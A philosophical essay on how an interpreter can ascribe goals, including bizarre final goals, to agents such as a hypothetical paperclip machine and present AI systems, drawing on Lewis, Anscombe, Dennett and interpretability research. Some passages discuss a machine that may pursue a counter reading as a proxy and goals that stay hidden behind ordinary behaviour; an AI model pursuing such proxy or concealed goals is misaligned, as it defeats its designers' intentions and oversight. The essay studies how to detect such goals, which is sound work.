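This idea comes from Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), which describes two characters who feel pain. The madman is human, but his pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to make it stop. The Martian reacts to pain much as we do, but he has a hydraulic system instead of neurons. Lewis argues that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the typical role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that makes most humans groan and flinch, and the Martian is in the state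 that makes most Martians do so. The Martian would feel no pain if pain were a certain state of the human brain, and the madman would feel none if a state had to make the individual himself groan and flinch to count as pain.

We can treat desires in the same way. Suppose a certain brain state leads nearly everyone in it to court reporters and seek applause. Karl is in this state too, but it leads him only to tidy his shed. If we interpreted Karl alone, we would say he wants a tidy shed. On Lewis's view he wants fame, because that state is the desire for fame in human beings.

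Lewis presents this as a compromise between two intuitions. One is that a mental state can occasionally have abnormal effects. The other is that what Karl wants should depend only on Karl, not on what causes what in other people. Lewis therefore allows exceptions but holds that they must be rare. A whole species that made paperclips all day and never sought attention could not consist of deviants who wanted to be famous.

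Lewis (1994) adds a vaguer limit in *Reduction of Mind*. He allows for a complete paralytic with a rich mental life, and for a madman whose mental states have bizarre causes and effects. But he thinks such stories stop making sense at some indefinite point, because the states no longer deserve names like "pain" and "desire".

Choosing a kind settles whose behaviour an interpreter should consider, but not which desires are reasonable. If every Martian makes paperclips as eagerly as we look for food, she can't dismiss one Martian's paperclip-making as an aberration. But to decide whether Martians want paperclips for their own sake or believe that paperclips please the gods, she still needs a view about which beliefs and desires are reasonable for Martians.

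She also needs a way to describe what Martians do. Lewis points out that if we describe a kick by the bend of the knee and the speed of the foot, the description won't apply to aliens with bodies unlike ours. If we call it a pass to a team-mate, we have already assumed an intention. He suggests saying instead that the foot moved in a way that, on flat ground in normal gravity, would have sent a suitably placed ball to a team-mate. This could be true of a mindless contraption, so we can say it without assuming anything about minds. We can describe the paperclip machine's movements in the same way, by what they would do to a length of wire.

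Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, uses six mice to illustrate a problem with relying on what is typical. Each mouse has five neurons, each of type a or type b, and no two mice have the same number of each type. The three mice with mostly a-type neurons behave in one way, and the three with mostly b-type neurons behave in another. The obvious scheme ascribes one mental state to the first three mice and a different state to the others. But if we allow one exception for each state, we can swap any mouse in the first group with any mouse in the second and call both of them deviants. There is then no fact about which state any of the mice is in.

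The problem is worse in a large population, where one swap makes hardly any difference to what is typical. Elliott calculates that if a New Yorker changed places with someone from Los Angeles who was two feet taller, the average height in New York would rise by about 70 nanometres. Swapping someone who wants fame with someone who doesn't would likewise leave what is typical of each group the same. Elliott concludes that, on Lewis's theory as it stands, we could probably interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires.

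An interpreter could respond by preferring schemes with fewer exceptions. This gives the obvious answer about the mice, but Elliott thinks it creates more problems than it solves. It also might leave no deviants at all, since she can often reduce the number of exceptions by putting Karl in the group whose members behave as he does. She could instead prefer schemes that group individuals by more natural physical states, such as "having mostly a-type neurons" rather than "having at least four a-type neurons, or none". Elliott sees difficulties here too, but this remedy fits Lewis's example of the calculator, in which the defective unit is in the same recognizable hardware state as the others. It also suggests that an interpreter would have to find a state inside the paperclip machine that also occurs in other members of its kind, and that leads most of them to seek money, before she could say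 that the machine wants money because its kind does.

### An agent that is the only one of its design

In *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists four criteria that Lewis gives for the appropriate population. It might be our own, since "pain" is our word. It might be one that the individual belongs to, one in which the individual is not exceptional, or a natural kind such as a species. We can add the paperclip machine to Lewis's cases:

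| Agent | Population | Ours? | Includes the agent? | Agent unexceptional? | Natural kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Martian | Martians | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Madman | Humans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paperclip machine | Machines of its design | No | Yes | Yes, unless it is faulty | Doubtful |

Lewis writes that it would be right to interpret Karl by himself if he were a unique being. But even a unique being may belong to a kind with other members, because Lewis also counts possible individuals, including Karl as he might have been. Elliott gives several reasons for counting possible individuals. One is that whether someone is in a certain mental state should not depend on whether a scientist on a remote island has made a dozen clones of someone else who reacts oddly to it. Another is that people have had only a tiny fraction of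 the desires they could have, so a scheme that covers the rest has to consider how people would behave in brain states nobody has ever been in. By the same reasoning, the paperclip machine's kind includes the other machines the company might have built to the same plans.

This matters if the machine is faulty. Suppose its plans specify a state that would make any sound unit produce paperclips, but the only actual unit has a loose connection, so the state makes it sort screws. If possible units count equally, the machine wants paperclips and is in the position of Lewis's madman. But in a passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis extends the human population to other worlds "only to an extent that does not make the actual majority exceptional". Here the actual majority is the one faulty machine. If we apply the same limit, we exclude possible units that would make it exceptional, and it wants to sort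 screws.

Elliott thinks we should reject the limit, because it seems conceivable that the only person ever to feel pain would react to it oddly. Another reason to reject it is that the company could give the machine a desire for paperclips without touching it. If the company built two more units that worked properly, the first would become the exception. A temporary fault is easier to deal with, because Lewis's schemes also cover an individual at different times. If the machine sorted screws for one day and made paperclips for the rest of the year, that day would be the exception.

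An interpreter could also choose a wider kind. Suppose the company uses the same control unit in all its machines, and in most of them the state that drives the paperclip machine leads them to make whatever customers have ordered. The paperclip machine then wants to fill orders if the kind is all the company's machines, but wants to make paperclips if the kind is its own design. Lewis accepts that nothing may settle which kind is right. We can then say that the agent has only the attitudes that all the competing schemes assign or, as he puts it, "more daringly", that it has every attitude that any of them assigns. The machine would have neither goal on the first policy and both on the second.

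Lewis considers the possibility that people's brains differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and some of his counterparts. He would accept this individualistic approach if the facts required it, but not on principle. The facts might well require it for artificial agents that learn, since two machines built to the same plans could store what they learn in quite different ways.

### Histories that explain a goal

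If the kind provides so little guidance, an interpreter can turn to the agent's history. Suppose the engineers tried thousands of controllers, kept the ones that made the most paperclips, made small changes to them and repeated the process. The interpreter can then explain why the machine would want paperclips, even if she can't see what is good about them. The principle of humanity would then seem to support ascribing this desire to the machine, even though Lewis's 1974 version of charity counts against it.

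It is debatable whether this is still the principle of humanity. A person's history can make a strange desire intelligible by letting us imagine acquiring it, as we can with the child who made paperclip chains with a grandfather. The machine's history doesn't let us do this, because nothing in it is human except the engineers, whereas a language model at least learns from human writing. We understand the machine's goal by learning what someone made it for, as we do with the shape of a corkscrew.

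Grandy's principle was meant to help us predict behaviour by imagining ourselves in the agent's place, and we can still do most of this with the machine. We can predict a chess program by pretending to care about its king and asking what we would do next. Likewise, we can pretend to want paperclips and work out that we would order more wire when supplies ran low. We have to learn the goal from the machine's history, because imagining ourselves in its place would not reveal it, but the rest of the pattern of beliefs and desires is familiar. This extends Grandy's principle, but the principle still helps us predict behaviour.

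One might object that the extended principle is too permissive. Every desire has some cause, so if any cause could make a desire intelligible, a blow on the head could make a craving for a saucer of mud intelligible, and Lewis's presumption against ascribing such cravings would exclude nothing. The interpreter should therefore require a history that not only caused the desire but is of a sort that tends to produce that desire rather than others. If geologists built a machine to bring back samples of mud, the interpreter has reason to expect it to have a goal concerning mud before she has seen it do anything. A blow on the head gives her no such reason to expect a craving for mud, even if it causes one.

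A history also supports one goal over another only to the extent that the process that produced the goal could distinguish between them. Suppose the engineers judged each controller by a counter at the end of the production line. In every trial, the number on the counter rose together with the number of paperclips made in the factory and the number in the world. The engineers wanted paperclips, but their wishes affected the selection only through the counter. The machine's history therefore makes a desire for a high number on the counter about as intelligible as a desire for paperclips, and an interpreter needs other evidence to choose between them.

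The case would be different if the engineers had written a description of the goal into the machine, and the machine used that description to choose what to do. The history would then include a statement of the goal. A radical interpreter would first have to work out what the engineers meant by the statement, but she could apply the ordinary principles to them because they are human.

An agent's history often matters less than its behaviour. Having watched their dogs, owners say that the dogs like to roll in dead fish, without seeing the attraction themselves or knowing how dogs came to be like this. The paperclip machine's history would matter most if its behaviour fitted several interpretations equally well, and we would then have to weigh that history against the presumption that basic desires are not bizarre.

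There is a good case for giving that presumption less weight here. Lewis thinks our common-sense theory of persons developed over thousands of years of people closely observing one another. None of those people had a designer who chose what they would want. Lewis says we should not dismiss the possibility that the theory also applies to space aliens, and much of its account of how beliefs and desires lead to action might well apply to them. But the theory's assumptions about what people want for its own sake seem much less likely to hold for an agent that somebody built for a purpose.

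If a history of design can make a goal intelligible, then almost any goal that someone can describe has a possible history that would make it intelligible. The principle of humanity would therefore rule out almost no goals as impossible. It would still help an interpreter decide what a particular agent wants, given its actual history, but it would not show that no agent could want paperclips.

### Rational standards for other minds

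Our theories of rationality come from the human case, so an interpreter who follows Williams and looks for the most rational interpretation still relies on a human standard, even if not on what humans value. Williams suggests, for example, that the ordinary theory of rational deduction presupposes that beliefs have a structure like that of language. Assumptions like this about human minds let him explain why our moral concepts keep the same reference and how we manage to talk about absolutely everything. He thinks we should be able to make similar predictions about an alien psychology. To do so, we would need either an account of how alien minds are organized and what rationality is for them, or an abstract theory of rationality that presupposes nothing about a particular sort of mind, "which we don't have ready to hand".

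These two approaches would treat the paperclip machine differently. If what is rational depends on the sort of mind an agent has, there might be minds for which paperclips are worth wanting for their own sake. The interpreter could not rule this out by observing that no human has a reason to want them. But she would need a way to discover the machine's standards of rationality without already knowing what it believes and wants. Otherwise she could pick any interpretation and choose standards that made the machine perfectly rational under it.

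A single abstract theory would avoid this problem, since the same standards would apply to the machine and to us. Consistency, learning from evidence and taking the means to one's ends are the parts of rationality that are easiest to state without mentioning human beings. An agent can satisfy all of these while wanting nothing but paperclips. If the theory also included a list of things worth wanting, its defenders would need to justify the list by something other than human beings wanting what is on it.

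## Testing whether an agent has a bizarre final goal

An interpreter who accepts that an agent might want paperclips for their own sake still has to find out whether a particular agent does. If the agent can talk, she could ask it, but some philosophers think that for certain goals no answer should convince her.

### The saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggests an experiment for anyone who believes that people can want just anything. He should tell someone "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. Yao's *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (2019) reads Anscombe as saying that if there is no explanation of this kind,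 the listener has to conclude that the speaker is "a babbling loon".

Anscombe calls a satisfactory answer a desirability characterization. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, gives the example of a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow because any farm like his could do with one. We may have no idea why such a farm could do with one, but it would be absurd to ask him why he wants what he could do with, so the questions stop there. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, imagines someone who queues for a roller coaster to get a ticket, gets the ticket to go on the ride, and goes on the ride because it is fun. Fun is what gives the ride a point, not a further goal that the ride is a means to. The paperclip maker bends wire to make a clip, and makes the clip so that there will be more clips. That tells us its final goal, but not what it finds desirable about there being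 more clips.

The man can't satisfy Anscombe by saying that it is good to have mud because, as Gosling explains, this only commits him to saying in what way it is good. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", although he may be wrong to think that the mud has it. If he wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rheumatism, he meets this requirement, since health is a real good even if mud does nothing for rheumatism.

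Anscombe accepts "no particular reason" as an answer to why someone did something, since people sometimes rap on a gong because they feel like it. But according to Millgram, she argues that nobody could give this answer about most of what they do. An agent that spent its whole life planning for more paperclips therefore could not explain its behavior this way.

Lewis borrowed the example in "Reduction of Mind". In a passage that Elliott quotes, he writes that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", where a bedrock craving is a basic desire. The claim is one of the defeasible presumptions of his later theory, although it sounds like an absolute ban.

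Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in Its Place" describes a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear anything, and the idea of radios being on doesn't attract him. Quinn concludes that the man has no reason to turn them on. The example is an objection to theories on which a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to make someone act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory of this kind the most widely held account of desire. It also quotes Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and by that sign the man does want radios to be on.

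### Seeing no point and having no desire

The mud and radio examples clearly support the claim that we can't see the point of wanting mud. To conclude that nobody wants it, we also need a premise about what desires are.

Our failure to see the point may be our own fault. In *The Object of Desire*, Platts imagines an outsider who lives among people with strange customs, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. After taking part for a while, he finds that he wants to do these things himself, before he can say what is good about them. He is now as puzzled by himself as by his hosts, but his case shows that people can have a desire without being able to say what its point is. Platts adds that understanding what other people see in something may take considerable effort, and that the effort can teach us about needs we had overlooked.

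Platts still thinks the man with the saucer is in a worse position, partly because it isn't clear whether he wants to be given the mud, to own it, or to have it at his disposal. James Lenman suggests that this is the whole problem, and that anyone who wants something very weird should spell it out as a complete proposition. The paperclip maker would pass this test easily, since "there are as many paperclips as possible" is a complete proposition. Yao replies that spelling a desire out doesn't make it intelligible. We can state exactly what a compulsive hand-washer is driven to do, such as wash her hands seven more times, and still not understand it as something she wants.

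Yao thinks a desire is intelligible, in the sense she has in mind, only if we could respond to it as we respond to cruelty or kindness. We resent cruelty and are grateful for kindness. But if a man collects every green book in his house, spreads them out on the roof and says he has no particular reason, we don't criticize him; we try to manage or treat him, or we keep our distance. Yao grants that philosophers may also use "desire" in a thinner sense, for any state that moves people to act. In that sense the man does want the books on the roof, and if someone takes away his ladder, we should expect him to look for another.

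An interpreter who is trying to predict an agent's behaviour needs only the thinner sense, and this affects how she should treat the agent's history. Kieran Setiya discusses a thirsty man who puts a coin into a pencil sharpener because he has been conditioned to, and thinks that the conditioning makes his behaviour intelligible as an action. Yao disagrees, and says that learning about the conditioning may even strengthen our impression that the man works like a mechanism. Yao would probably say the same about a machine whose engineers selected it for making paperclips. But the machine's history would still help us predict what it will do, whether or not it makes sense to resent it for what it does.

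Anscombe's examples have become a standard argument for the guise of the good thesis, which Tenenbaum defines in *Guise of the Good* (2013) as the view that an agent in some way thinks that whatever it desires or pursues is good. Davidson thought the thesis had an air of self-evidence. Talbot Brewer, whom Yao cites among its defenders, infers from it that we can see someone as an agent only if we assume that we share some values with them, or at least that we can make sense of each other's values. The thesis would explain why the man with the books puzzles us. He is in full control of what he is doing and could stop if he liked, so he isn't acting under a compulsion, but there seems to be nothing about it that he could think good.

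The thesis does not obviously rule out wanting paperclips. Some of its defenders regard it as purely formal: it describes the structure of desire and places no limits on what people can think good. An agent could then want paperclips if it thought more paperclips would be better. Yao argues that a formal thesis can't explain our puzzlement, because we would be just as puzzled if the man told us that having books on the roof was good in itself. To explain it, the thesis must require him to see a kind of good in it that a human being could plausibly see. This version might exclude a desire for paperclips in human beings, but only by relying on facts about human beings.

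Bernard Williams rejected the thesis altogether. As Orsi reconstructs his objection in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". Someone can want to hear a song again without having any opinion about whether that would be good. Michael Stocker gives the harder example of people in a foul mood, who may want to destroy something precisely because doing so would be bad. Defenders usually answer that such people must see some good in it, such as a chance to exercise their power. This may be true of some of them, but the only reason to think it is true of all of them is that the thesis requires it.

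Gosling's breakfast example makes the extra step easier to see. He is on holiday, walking around a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If we ask what he wants breakfast for, he has no answer. If we suggest that he enjoys it, or that it keeps him going through the morning, he may agree, but he hadn't thought of either until we asked, so neither was his reason for looking. Gosling concedes that one might call this defective reasoning. But he certainly wants breakfast, and he is acting on that desire sensibly.

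Gosling also suggests that answers such as health, pleasure or breakfast end our questions because so many people pursue these things that nobody is surprised by them. If he is right, we keep questioning the man with the mud because hardly anyone wants mud. That is a reason to be surprised by his desire, but not to deny that he has it.

As a compromise, Yao agrees with Stocker that people can want what seems bad to them, but thinks that what human beings naturally find attractive still limits what they can want. These limits allow for wanting to smash a vase but rule out wanting a saucer of mud. They are plausible for people, but if the agent isn't human, an interpreter would have to find out what attracts it, which again means watching what it does.

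### Finding choices that separate the goals

An interpreter can test whether an agent has a bizarre goal in four steps.

1. List the goals that might explain its behaviour, along with the beliefs that each would require.
2. Find choices that the agent would make differently depending on which goal it had.
3. Change what the agent knows, and see whether its choices change accordingly.
4. Check whether the goals that remain have gerrymandered contents.

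For the paperclip maker, the list of candidate goals should include money as well as paperclips. It should also include goals that differ only slightly from making paperclips, such as a high number on the factory's counter or the approval of whoever is watching. An interpreter who leaves a goal off the list will never find evidence for it, however many tests she runs.

Simply offering an agent paperclips or cash won't show which it wants, because it could trade one for the other. The offer therefore needs conditions. The agent can have either 1,000 clips added to a store from which nobody may ever remove or sell them, or $50 that it may not spend on clips or wire. The agent must also have no other money. Otherwise it could pay its rent with the $50 and spend what it had set aside for rent on wire. An agent that understands and believes these conditions should take the clips if it wants clips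 and the cash if it wants money.

She can learn more by changing what the agent knows, since Lewis's notion of fit also covers what the agent would do given other evidence. Suppose she shows the agent that the price of clips has collapsed and the price of staples has doubled. An agent that wants money should start making staples. Suppose instead she shows it that somebody melts down the day's clips every night. An agent that wants money shouldn't care as long as it gets paid, but one that wants more clips to exist should start guarding the warehouse.

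Pautz gives an example of the usual presumption in favour of ordinary desires. Sally, a human ancestor without language, sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as taking it for a lump of mud and wanting to eat mud. Pautz explains that, on Williams's theory, the better interpretation is that she sees a tomato and wants to eat it, because this is more reasonable and fits her behaviour equally well. He adds that the theory favours reasonable desires only if there are no "countervailing behavioural dispositions". Sally would have such a disposition if she often passed over tomatoes to scoop up wet earth and swallow it, even when she could see and smell what it was.

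The last step deals with goals that no test so far could have ruled out. Suppose the agent has chosen paperclips every time this year. It might want as many paperclips as possible, or it might want paperclips until the end of December and staples after that. Both goals predict everything it has done. The interpreter should presume that the agent does not have the second goal, because that goal contains an arbitrary switch that nothing about the agent explains. She can drop this presumption if the agent starts stockpiling staples in November.

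### The odds on paperclips

We can put numbers on the second step by supposing, for now, that the agent wants either money or paperclips, and that the interpreter starts with odds of a million to one in favour of money. She then offers the agent a choice between clips in the store and $50. Since no agent is perfectly reliable, we assume that it takes the clips with probability 0.9 if it wants clips and 0.1 if it wants money.

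By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of these two probabilities each time the agent takes the clips:

new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.1 = old odds × 9

If the agent takes the cash, she multiplies by 0.1 / 0.9, which is the same as dividing by 9. A cash choice therefore cancels out a clip choice, and all that matters is how many more times the agent has taken the clips than the cash.

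| Clip choices minus cash choices | Odds for the paperclip goal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 729 to 1,000,000 | 0.07% |
| 6 | 531,441 to 1,000,000 | 35% |
| 7 | 4,782,969 to 1,000,000 | 83% |
| 8 | 43,046,721 to 1,000,000 | 98% |

So seven clip choices are enough to make the paperclip goal more likely than not. An agent that wanted paperclips would sometimes take the cash by mistake, so on average it would need about nine choices to pick clips seven more times than cash. An agent that wanted money could also reach that lead through repeated mistakes, but the chance that it would ever do so is 1 in 4,782,969.

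The starting odds have a fairly small effect on how many choices the interpreter needs to see. If they were a thousand to one against the bizarre goal, four clip choices would be enough, and if they were a billion to one, ten would be. Two interpreters who disagree by a factor of a million about how strange the goal is would therefore agree that it was probable after ten choices. How strongly each choice favours one account over the other matters much more. If the agent would take the clips with probability 0.6 on one account and 0.4 on the other, each clip choice would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the interpreter would need 35.

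If both goals predict a choice equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The agent will go to work on an ordinary morning whether it wants paperclips or money. After watching it do so for forty years, the interpreter should still put the odds at a million to one against the paperclip goal. So an agent could have a bizarre goal for a long time without anyone noticing, and its ordinary behaviour doesn't show that its goal is ordinary.

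The calculation assumes that, given the agent's goal, each choice is independent of the others. If the agent took the clips because it had mixed up the two buttons, it would do the same thing every time, and seven choices would be hardly better evidence than one. The interpreter should therefore vary the layout of the buttons, the wording of the offer and the amount of cash.

### If charity helps to fix the desire

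The million-to-one odds measure how unusual it would be to want paperclips, on the assumption that there is already a fact about what the agent wants and charity is evidence about it. If charity instead helps make it true that the agent wants one thing rather than another, the calculation has to change in a way that depends on how strong charity is.

Suppose charity only breaks ties, as it roughly does in Lewis's later theory, which puts fit first. The interpreter's trials are still useful, because she learns from them what the agent is disposed to do. But once she knows its dispositions, the million-to-one odds no longer matter. If the agent would steadily take the clips even though it knew it couldn't sell them, then a desire for money combined with ordinary beliefs doesn't fit. The paperclip interpretation fits better, so she can reject the money interpretation immediately instead of gradually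 finding it less likely. Charity matters again only if another interpretation fits as well as the paperclip one, such as one that combines a desire for money with strange beliefs.

Charity might instead completely rule out final goals that humans can see no point in. The odds for the paperclip goal then start at zero and stay there, however many times we multiply them by 9. An interpreter who accepts this rule has to explain the agent's choices differently. She may say that the agent wants money and believes it will one day be able to sell the clips. If it keeps taking clips after we convince it that it will never be able to sell them, she has to attribute another false belief to it, and then another. Or she may say that it has no desires and only behaves as if it wanted paperclips. To predict what it will do tomorrow, she would then still have to work out what an agent that wanted paperclips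 would do.

Dennett's view explains why this is unsatisfactory. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes taking the intentional stance towards something, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires given those beliefs. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts in detail has beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides could show that they weren't real.

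Ascribing a goal to something is justified only if it helps us predict behaviour that we couldn't predict as easily without it. Dennett points out that we could describe a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believing that it is already there. We could then predict that it won't move, but we knew that anyway. We can also predict what an alarm clock will do without mentioning desires, by assuming that it will work as its maker designed it to, which Dennett calls the design stance. If the paperclip maker is a press bolted to the floor, the design stance is enough. Suppose instead that it orders more wire when it runs out, finds another supplier when the first goes bankrupt, and pulls wire out of the fence when there are no suppliers left. Its movements in the three cases have almost nothing in common, but we could have predicted all of them if we had known that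 it wanted to make paperclips.

We can ask the same thing about Quinn's man. If all he does is flip the switch when a radio is in front of him, we can predict his behaviour from this one reflex without mentioning a desire. If he also carries spare batteries, learns to repair old sets and chooses hotels by how many radios they have, the reflex no longer explains what he does. Dennett would then say that the man wants radios to be on, though Quinn could still insist that the man has no reason to turn them on.

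Dennett uses charity as a starting point. He first ascribes desires for things such as survival, food and comfort, and holds that ascribing a bizarre or harmful desire, like ascribing a false belief, requires a special story. But on his view, if the special story predicts better, the desire is real. This seems to leave no room for an absolute bar on ascribing bizarre desires. An interpreter who says that the agent wants money can explain every choice after it has happened by ascribing enough false beliefs. But she can't predict which false belief she will have to ascribe next unless she secretly uses the paperclip goal.

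Some philosophers reject Dennett's standard. Peacocke, for example, denied that a human body controlled by a computer on Mars would have any desires, even if it behaved exactly as we would expect a person to. But this kind of argument counts as much against ascribing hunger to that body as against ascribing a love of paperclips, so it doesn't support a special rule against bizarre goals.

### Familiar goals and invented ones

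Two mistakes are particularly easy to make when using the test. An interpreter may assume that behaviour serves a familiar goal when it would also serve many others. Or she may invent a strange goal to explain something the agent did because of a false belief or a slip.

Money is the clearest example of the first mistake, because it is useful for almost anything. A paperclip maximizer with a job would save hard, keep careful accounts and ask for a rise, and we could easily take it for an agent that wants a comfortable life. Gosling gives a subtler example, a lover of food who has become convinced that only healthy food is really enjoyable. He buys a nut cutlet, and when we ask why, he truthfully says that it is healthy. Since health is a good reason to buy food, we stop asking and take him for a hypochondriac, though all he wants is pleasure. Someone can thus give a true, sincere and easily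 understood answer without revealing their final goal. To find out his, we would have to offer him something healthy but disgusting and see whether he still wanted it.

To illustrate the second mistake, we can add a third account to the two compared so far. On this account, the agent wants money but doesn't believe the conditions of the offer, and expects to sell the clips for a fortune. Suppose the interpreter thinks this is a thousand times less likely than the ordinary money account, and therefore a thousand times more likely than the paperclip account. An agent with this false belief would also take the clips with probability 0.9. After the agent has chosen the clips seven times, the interpreter shows it what happens when it tries to sell a box from the store, and every buyer refuses. If it wants money, it should now take the cash, so on the third account the probability that it takes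 the clips falls to 0.1. Suppose it takes the clips four more times.

| Account | At the start | After seven clip choices | After four more, once it knows it can't sell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, believes the conditions | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| Wants money, expects to sell the clips | 0.1% | 99.9% | 13% |
| Wants paperclips | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 87% |

The seven choices that seemed to establish the paperclip goal now mostly support the false-belief account. They ruled out an ordinary desire for money but did not distinguish between the two remaining accounts. The next four choices did, because the interpreter had changed what the agent knew. If she had just repeated the original offer four more times, the probability of the paperclip account would have stayed at about 0.1 per cent.

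An interpreter should also look for explanations that involve neither a strange goal nor a strange belief. Millgram mentions Anscombe's case of a man who says he is going upstairs to get his camera, although he knows it is in the cellar. Before concluding that he values climbing stairs for its own sake, the interpreter should check whether he has momentarily forgotten where the camera is. Platts describes a lonely husband who kisses a photograph of his wife before he goes to sleep. He probably doesn't value kissing photographs for its own sake, and he certainly doesn't think the photograph is his wife. An interpreter who assumes that every action must come from a goal and a belief about how to achieve it would wrongly insist on one or the other. Platts calls such acts substitution activities and thinks they are very common.

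Habit can produce a whole life of apparently purposeful behaviour. Gosling's traveller eats breakfast because he always has, but Gosling also imagines someone for whom breakfast is one of the important things in life. Neither can say what breakfast is good for, but the second person would be scandalized by the question. He would presumably also get up at four to have breakfast before an early train, when the first would do without. An agent that makes paperclips out of habit may well stop if someone moves its press to another building, whereas one that wants there to be more paperclips will go and look for the press.

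## Ascribing goals to present AI systems

Lewis imagined someone who knew every physical fact about Karl. Nobody has known that much about a person, but the developers of an AI system know nearly that much about it. They can record every calculation it performs, run it again from the same starting point, and change a single number inside it to see what else changes. Many present systems can also talk, unlike the paperclip machine. This access and the systems' ability to talk ought to make interpretation easier, although what the systems say may also mislead the interpreter.

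### Reading goals from computations

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) treats AI systems as new subjects for radical interpretation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a system's behavior by its internal mechanisms, and much of their work is a search for concepts. For example, researchers found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they amplified the pattern, the model talked obsessively about the bridge.

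Chalmers thinks that we need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, since believing that a war has begun is very different from having a war as a goal. He calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. The interpreter starts from computational facts about the system, including its algorithm, inputs, outputs, history, weights and activations, and may also need facts about its environment. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of the system's beliefs and goals. In Chalmers's example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

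To ascribe attitudes to a system on the basis of its computations, we need a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to information, use, or both. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On a use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. The classic use principle for goals is roughly that a system desires p when it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true.

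Existing methods work much better for beliefs than for goals. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the network's activations which squares held black tiles. When they altered the activations to represent a black tile as white, the network made moves consistent with a white tile there. They could train the probe because they knew where the tiles were. Training a probe for goals in the same way would require systems whose goals were already known, and goals are what the interpreter is trying to find out. Engineers could build such systems, but a probe that worked on them might fail on a system that had acquired its goals differently.

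Inspecting a system's internal states could still distinguish some goals that fit its behaviour equally well. Take the paperclip machine whose engineers selected it by the number on a counter. Suppose researchers find one state in it that tracks the number of clips, another that tracks the number on the counter, and a third that scores possible plans. In the factory, the first two always agree. The researchers could raise the machine's estimate of how many clips a plan would produce without changing its estimate of what the counter would show. If the plan's score goes up, that is evidence that the machine wants clips. If the score changes only when they alter the counter estimate, the machine probably wants a high number on the counter. The same method could provide evidence of whether the machine cares about clips in a galaxy it will never see, which its ordinary choices might never reveal.

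Other ties would remain, such as the one between an agent's apparent goals and Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed version of them. To break that tie, we need an assumption about what desires are, such as Chalmers's view that having beliefs and desires plausibly involves doing what one believes will bring about what one wants. Researchers' labels for internal states may also be imprecise. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern sometimes responds to other bridges, and a state labelled "paperclips" might respond to staples. Even a complete record of the computations might therefore not settle whether the machine wants paperclips or small pieces of bent wire.

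### Whether language models want anything

Chalmers says that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature is 70 degrees, in a generalized sense of "goal" that does not require a mind. Most of the dispute about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, is about attitudes in a fuller sense. These models learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then usually train them further to act as assistants.

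Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written but add no content of their own. They defend this view against the objection that models produce new sentences, because even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human writing. New names are a harder case. Suppose a chatbot draws an unfamiliar shape and calls it a "blent". Nobody has used the word before, so human usage can't explain how it comes to refer to that shape. An intention to name the shape would explain it. The resulting argument is conditional:

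1. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.
2. This hypothesis explains well how language models use new names.
3. So if interpretationism is true, there is a good case that language models have these attitudes.

Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that interpretationism is true. They also stress that on this view very simple creatures could have attitudes, and that having them need not require consciousness. Only the second premise concerns desires, and it supports ascribing just a modest one, such as wanting to pick out a certain shape with a certain word. It supports no conclusion about the model's final goals.

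Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations, because the models satisfy key conditions of the leading theories of representation. They leave open whether the models also have stable dispositions to act. Of the two, only dispositions to act bear on desire, since a map can represent a city without wanting anything. Evidence like the Othello experiment therefore supports ascribing something like beliefs to the models, but provides very little evidence about whether they have desires.

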